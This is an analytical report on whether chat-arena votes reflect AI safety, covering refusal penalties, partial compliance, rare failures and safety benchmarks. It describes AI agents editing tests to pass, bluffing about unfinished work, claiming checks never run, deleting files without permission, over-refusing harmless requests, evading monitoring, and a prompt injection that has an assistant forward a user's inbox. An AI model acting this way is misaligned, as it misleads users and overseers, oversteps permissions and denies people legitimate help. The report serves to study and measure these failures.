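In a sense, a man who wants to read his ex-girlfriend's messages votes correctly when he votes against a model that refuses to help, since the refusal is no use to him. The mistake is to read the model's lower score in the ranking as a sign that it is worse. A vote against a justified refusal lowers the score by as much as a vote against a needless one, so a model that has lost 6 points to refusals may be too timid or may have good judgement.

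The research doesn't show how much of the penalty falls on over-refusals and how much on justified refusals. Pasch found that refusals did less badly on highly sensitive prompts, so an over-refusal probably loses more votes than a justified refusal. But the strongest examples Movva and colleagues found were correct refusals, which also lost heavily.

Counting refusals wouldn't solve the problem. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) argue in *RefusalBench* that the refusal rate misranks leading models on prompts from biological research. Two models might each refuse 5% of a biologist's questions, one rejecting requests to help make a pathogen more dangerous and the other refusing to discuss malaria. To tell them apart, someone has to decide, before seeing the responses, which prompts a model should answer.

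Votes can also penalize honesty in technical refusals, because "I don't know" will often lose to a guess. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people rated genuine answers highest, false ones second and refusals last. Arena's factuality score can partly offset this, since a refusal without checkable claims can't lose the fact comparison.

In 2024 Arena added a version of its leaderboard that leaves out battles in which a model refused. This removes the penalty for over-refusals as well as for justified ones. A model that refused a fifth of all harmless questions would be judged only on the rest, and one that refused the questions it was likely to answer badly could look better than it is. The filtered leaderboard is more useful when compared with the original, because the gap between a model's two scores indicates how much refusals lower its score.

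Arena's rules also affect how often models have a good reason to refuse. The site's early terms of use prohibited illegal, harmful, violent, racist or sexual uses, which presumably discouraged some dangerous prompts. Movva and colleagues still found many toxic requests.

### Whether softer refusals help

Instead of refusing outright, a model can comply partially by giving general information without the details someone would need to act on it. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) describes an experiment in which 480 participants judged 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. Partial compliance cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals.

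The participants also rated how ethically appropriate each reply was. The type of reply explained about 22% of the variation in these ratings, while the asker's purpose explained almost none (0.04%). People may therefore approve of a helpful reply even when they have reason to distrust the request, which is a reason not to treat approval as a measure of safety.

Explaining a refusal seems to help less than giving a partial answer. In the experiment on false answers and refusals, explaining occasional refusals raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but people still preferred false answers. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) summarises earlier user studies with similar results, in which people generally preferred refusals that gave reasons and suggested alternatives.

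Kireyev found a similar pattern in real conversations with a version of GPT-4 Turbo. Short refusals made users 16.6 percentage points less likely to continue, and long ones 9.6 points less likely. The long refusals may have contained more useful material, or the model may have given them in response to different kinds of requests.

Developers appear to have room to improve how their models refuse. *Let Them Down Easy!* found that models rarely offered partial help on their own, and that reward models scored it too low. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, found that most models give ethical reasons and blame the user. Pasch's results suggest that voters punish this kind of refusal most.

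If partial help raised the win rate on refused prompts from 10% to 30%, a model that refuses 2% of prompts would lose about 3 points instead of 6. The gain on Arena could be smaller because participants in these experiments rated individual replies, whereas an Arena voter may see the partial answer next to a complete one. A general explanation of how phones protect messages would probably lose to a list of steps for bypassing that protection. Partial help also needs care because, for some requests, even general information could be what someone still needs to cause harm.

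### What the Claude models suggest

Anthropic's Claude models offer a rough check on whether voters dislike refusals enough to keep a cautious developer from the top of the ranking. Early versions had a reputation for refusing harmless requests, and when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it acknowledged that its previous models had often refused unnecessarily. In the winter before that release, Claude 2.1 ranked below Claude 2.0 on Arena, and Claude 2.0 ranked below the original Claude. Refusals are a plausible reason, since companies seldom release a less capable successor. By 22 November 2026, Claude models held fifth, eighth, ninth and tenth place on the Text Arena.

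Greater capability probably accounts for most of this rise. By the arithmetic above, a model that refused 10% of prompts would gain at most about 28 points if it stopped refusing altogether. The average model on Arena improved by about 220 points between May 2023 and August 2024 alone. A model can also rank highly while losing votes through refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on hard prompts in August 2024, after LMSYS corrected for style, even though it was among the models that gained most when Movva and colleagues reversed the votes against refusals.

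Fewer over-refusals probably also helped. Anthropic said that Claude 3 was much less likely to refuse borderline requests. Developers in general seem to have reduced refusals. When Movva and colleagues reversed the votes, newer and higher-ranked models tended to lose points, which they take as a sign that these models refuse less.

The evidence that better wording makes refusals less off-putting comes from OpenAI's models. Kireyev estimated that a refusal by the March 2023 version of GPT-4 made users 17.4 percentage points less likely to continue. The figure fell to 13.4 for the November 2023 version and 9.8 for the January 2024 version. OpenAI may have made the refusals more polite or more useful, but the users may also have changed. Kireyev found that a refusal by the same version of GPT-4o reduced the likelihood of continuing by 7.6 points among general users and 2.9 points in a sample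 with more risky prompts.

The Claude models' rise suggests that a developer known for caution can make up for the votes it loses to refusals if its models are good enough at everything else. But their rank doesn't show whether the newer models have dropped only needless refusals or some justified ones too.

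## Whether the ranking tracks safety beyond refusals

Voters see a model's refusals, but much unsafe behaviour doesn't appear on their screens, so they can't mark the model down for it. A model may do harm once in thousands of answers, only after a third party has tricked it, or in a way that the user discovers months later.

### Failures that votes miss

Imagine a model that gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 answers. An assistant that answers 100 million questions a day would then do so 10,000 times a day. In October 2026 Gemini 4 Argon, one of the leaders on the Text Arena, had about 4,900 battles. If it failed at this rate, the chance that none of those battles contained a failure would be

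(1 − 1/10,000)^4,900 ≈ 0.61

or 61%. If one failure did turn up and cost the model a battle it would otherwise have won, its win rate would fall by 0.02 percentage points and its score by about 0.14 points. The interval around Argon's score was 9 points either way.

Collecting more votes helps very slowly. A researcher would need about 235,000 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of telling this model from one that fails twice as often, even if somebody recognised every failure. Even common failures barely affect the score. If 1% of a model's answers were unsafe, voters noticed half of them, and each one they noticed turned an even battle into a loss, the model's score would fall by less than 2 points.

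Voters often can't tell that an answer is harmful because the harm comes later. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) cites the case of Air Canada, which was legally liable for a policy on bereavement fares that its chatbot had invented. A traveller who read that answer in a battle would have had no reason to vote against it. The paper also cites a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot, which had failed to respond properly to repeated expressions of suicidal thoughts. A voter who compares two replies sees only a few minutes of such a history. When an answer would harm somebody else, as with the man who wanted to read his ex-girlfriend's messages, the voter may prefer it.

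Other failures appear only when an attacker provokes them. In a prompt injection, for example, the attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email telling an assistant to forward the user's inbox. Ordinary voters don't plant such emails, and even people who set out to break a model usually fail. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, includes the results of a competition in November 2026. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, 2.8% of which got a model to break its rules, and nearly three-quarters of the participants never succeeded.

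### Ordinary conversation and conversation under pressure

Prolific, which recruits research participants, asked users directly which of two models they trusted more. In its HUMAINE study, 23,404 participants from 22 demographic groups in the United States and Britain talked with pairs of models drawn from a set of 28. They chose an overall winner and compared the models on four narrower dimensions: task performance and reasoning, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, and trust, ethics and safety. Participants declared a tie in 10% of the overall comparisons, but in 65% of those on trust, ethics and safety.

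This many ties could mean that the models were about equally safe, or that the conversations never gave them a chance to misbehave. Someone who asks for a packing list, for example, doesn't find out whether the model would help a stalker or lie about its own mistakes.

Petrova and Burden's study, also from Prolific, supports the second explanation. It tests 24 models on 904 scenarios in which behaving well has a downside, such as admitting an error or disappointing the user. The two largest groups test whether a model avoids manipulating people (239 scenarios) and whether it is honest (217). Others test whether it secretly works against the people in charge of it, refuses harmful requests, accepts correction and withstands attacks.

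In one scenario, a user presents a business plan whose figures don't work. When the model points this out, the user claims to have experience with a start-up accelerator. The model passes if it maintains its criticism. In many scenarios, a second AI model decides whether the conversation should escalate, so a model that shows weakness faces a harder follow-up. An AI judge then scores the whole conversation from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 is a pass. On Arena, the user with the business plan would also be the voter, and might well choose a model that gave in.

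The pass rates ran from 42.8% for Mistral Large 3 to 90.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which HUMAINE's participants had ranked first overall, came 14th. Several of the 24 models also have Arena scores from late 2025:

| Model | Arena score | Arena list | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 1,465 | general prompts | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,460 | general prompts | 89.9% |
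| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,450 | balanced by field | 62.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,439 | balanced by field | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,436 | balanced by field | 61.1% |

The five models' Arena scores are within 29 points of each other, so the highest-scoring model should beat the lowest in only about 54% of battles. Yet the two Claude models failed about a tenth of the scenarios and the other three at least a third. Five models are too few for a useful rank correlation, and their settings may differ between the two lists. The Arena scores are for Opus 4.5 without extended reasoning and Sonnet 4.5 with it, while Petrova and Burden list no reasoning settings for their models.

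The judge was Claude Opus 4.5, and Claude models took three of the top four places, but Petrova and Burden report negligible favouritism towards them. They also had 50 people mark 50 of the conversations, with five people marking each, and the judge's marks correlated with the human averages at 0.84. The average difference between the judge's marks and the human averages was 0.54 points on the five-point scale, compared with a gap of 0.93 between Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1. The judge agreed with people much less about which specific faults a conversation contained, so its marks are better evidence of which models behave worse than of exactly what they do wrong.

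The scenarios are also harsher than normal use. A separate panel rated a sample of them 3.86 out of 5 for plausibility, a moderate score that the researchers attribute to deliberate attacks among the scenarios. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly warns that many of the most alarming examples of AI misbehaviour come from staged stress tests. A pass rate of 62% therefore doesn't mean that a model misbehaves in 38% of everyday conversations, but it is still relevant to anyone whose users will include some who pressure the model.

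### Arena's Alignment Index

On 8 October 2026, Arena introduced the Alignment Index, which measures misbehaviour in ordinary use. It compares 27 models across about 90,000 agent sessions of the kind Arena uses for its agent ranking.

The index covers three kinds of failure. An unauthorised action is something an agent does without the user's permission, and Arena's example is deleting files. False attribution means crediting a statement to a source it didn't come from. Deceptive completion means bluffing about unfinished work, which Arena had already noticed. Arena also found agents claiming checks they never performed.

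The sessions come from the same platform as the votes, but the index doesn't measure popularity. A user may approve a program because the agent reports that all tests passed, while the session record lists the commands the agent ran and so shows whether it ran the tests.

Those records cover 90,000 sessions, so they are almost certainly read by an AI judge like the ones Arena uses to check facts and detect failed commands. Such a judge can easily verify some failures, but it can be much harder to decide whether an action was unauthorised, because "tidy up this folder" may or may not include permission to delete old drafts.

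According to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, several OpenAI models led Arena's preliminary safety index, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and a Claude Fable model ninth. Arena names GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models and reports that alignment is improving across generations. The Claude models ranked similarly on the Text Arena in November, with Opus 5.5 fifth and Fable 5.2 eighth. None of OpenAI's models was in the Text Arena's top fifteen that month, so someone using the chat ranking as a guide to safety would have missed the leaders of the safety index.

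The index has too few sessions to detect very rare failures. Ninety thousand sessions come to about 3,300 per model if Arena divides them evenly. A failure that occurs in 2% of sessions would then appear about 67 times, and the measured rate would be accurate to within roughly half a percentage point. But a model that wipes a company's database once in 10,000 sessions would have a 72% chance of never doing so in the sample. The index also depends on what users ask for, and few of them are attackers, so it provides little evidence about misuse or prompt injection.

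A weak agent may also have an advantage, because an agent that stops before it touches any files can't delete the wrong ones. Comparing failures per session therefore favours models that attempt less, unless Arena adjusts for how much each agent did.

Arena also has a commercial interest in the index, which gives it another product to sell. It launched the index on the day it announced $200 million in new funding. That interest is a reason to compare the index with tests by organisations that don't run the vote.

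### Agents that cheat

Some agents score well by exploiting how a task is checked instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent that has to make a failing test pass might edit the test, and the user would then see it pass and approve the work.

Gray Swan gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which they cheat. It keeps the tasks private so that developers can't train on them. In December 2026 iAfrica, summarising a report by TechCrunch, listed rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs.

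Two months earlier, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were only 10 points apart on the Text Arena, which means the higher-scoring model should win about 51% of their battles. Voters rated the two models almost equally, although one cheated about 15 times as often as the other in Gray Swan's tests.

Some of that difference could come from the settings. Arena ran both models at "high" reasoning effort, while iAfrica's summary gives no setting for Gray Swan's runs. Chat and agent work are also different tasks, and a model that cheats when a program checks its work may still answer chat questions honestly. But chance in the choice of scenarios can't explain such a large gap, because a rate of 62.8% means that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios. Small gaps deserve less weight, because one scenario can change a model's rate by up to 4 percentage points. The difference between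 Astra and Opus 5.5 could come from a single scenario.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has a similar test called CheatBench, which counts shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key or copying a competitor's work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports these results alongside an interview with Mantas Mazeika, one of its developers:

| Model | Gray Swan: runs with cheating | CheatBench: chance of cheating |
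|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| Grok | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | 78% (version not given) |
| Gemini | 62.8% (3.8 Flash) | 75% (version not given) |

Opus 5.5 cheated far less than the Grok and Gemini models on both tests. The results for OpenAI models seem inconsistent. On CheatBench, Muse Spark 1.3 had the second-lowest rate, at 39%, so any OpenAI model tested must have cheated at least as often. On Gray Swan's test, OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. The two organisations may have tested different OpenAI models, or their tasks may prompt cheating in different ways.

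Mazeika told IT Brew that telling a model to do its own work, or not to look up answers online, can sometimes control cheating effectively. A business that includes such instructions in every task may see much lower rates of cheating than in either test. Mazeika also warned that training can inadvertently teach models to evade monitoring, in which case the measured rates would be too low.

Grok 4.7 is the hardest case to interpret because it is among the best models on Arena's Alignment Index but cheated in half of Gray Swan's runs. Both results may be accurate. Gray Swan looks for cheating in tasks it designed, while many of Arena's users ask for research or planning that isn't checked automatically. The index also has no separate category for cheating and would detect it mainly when the agent gives a false account of its work. A company that wants an agent to work unsupervised on automatically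 checked tasks should give more weight to Gray Swan's figure.

The chat ranking tracks safety better on prompt injection. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, first and second on the Text Arena in November, were also the hardest to hijack. Attackers succeeded against them 2.5% and 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. They succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a much weaker model in chat, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a 64.7% rate for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 17% for Nemotron and 0.2% for Carbon. Nvidia helped Gray Swan develop 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks, but its own model's poor result shows no sign of favouritism.

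Something other than popularity with voters probably protects the Gemini models. Their developer has a large security staff, and the models may be better at telling a user's instructions from text in a document. Gray Swan's reward-hacking test covers 20 models, enough for a usable rank correlation if all of them were matched with Arena scores at the same settings. A positive correlation still wouldn't show whether votes track safety or whether votes and safety both follow capability.

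### When safety tests measure capability

Suppose votes and a safety test each have a correlation of 0.7 with capability and nothing else in common. They would then have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 with each other, and a reader could easily conclude that voters favour safe models. The standard way to remove the influence of capability is the partial correlation:

(r_vs − r_vc × r_sc) / √((1 − r_vc²) × (1 − r_sc²))

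Here v stands for votes, s for safety and c for capability, and each r is the correlation between two of them. In the example, the numerator is 0.49 − 0.49 = 0, so votes add no information about safety once capability is known.

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) showed that this problem affects many safety tests. The paper calculated a general capability score for dozens of models and compared it with their results on safety benchmarks. Scores on many of the benchmarks largely followed capability, so a developer could present ordinary progress as progress in safety. One such benchmark was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit falsehoods. A model that knows more facts will avoid more of these falsehoods, even if it's no more honest. Scores on Chatbot Arena, which the paper used as a measure of alignment with human preferences, also rose with capability. But more capable models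 scored worse on MACHIAVELLI, which tests for power-seeking and unethical conduct in text-based games.

MASK, a later benchmark by Ren and colleagues, tries to separate honesty from accuracy. It establishes what a model believes, then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure, so a sincere mistake doesn't count as a lie. Petrova and Burden cite its finding that honesty, measured this way, does not correlate with general capability.

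Tests of cheating can still be confounded by capability, because an agent that can do a task has less reason to cheat on it. Suppose two agents each cheat on half of the tasks they can't do. The stronger agent can do 90% of the tasks, so it cheats on 5% of them, while the weaker can do 40% and cheats on 30%. The measured rates differ sixfold, although the agents are equally willing to cheat. To separate willingness from need, a tester could report how often each agent cheats on tasks it has failed to solve honestly.

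Capability somewhat affects Prolific's results. Among the four Qwen3 models, the pass rate rises with size, from 52.7% for the smallest to 65.6% for the largest. Petrova and Burden also found that models that do well on one behaviour tend to do well on most others. They interpret this as a general alignment factor, comparable to general intelligence in people. Capability could produce the same pattern if it helps a model with every scenario, for instance by letting it recognise a trick.

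But capability can't be the whole explanation. Mistral Large 3 had the lowest pass rate of all 24 models, below two smaller Mistral models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 provide stronger evidence because they score almost the same on Epoch's capability index, at 146.2 and 146.9. Sonnet passed 90.0% of Prolific's scenarios and Gemini passed 62.4%, yet Gemini scored 11 points higher in Arena's voting.
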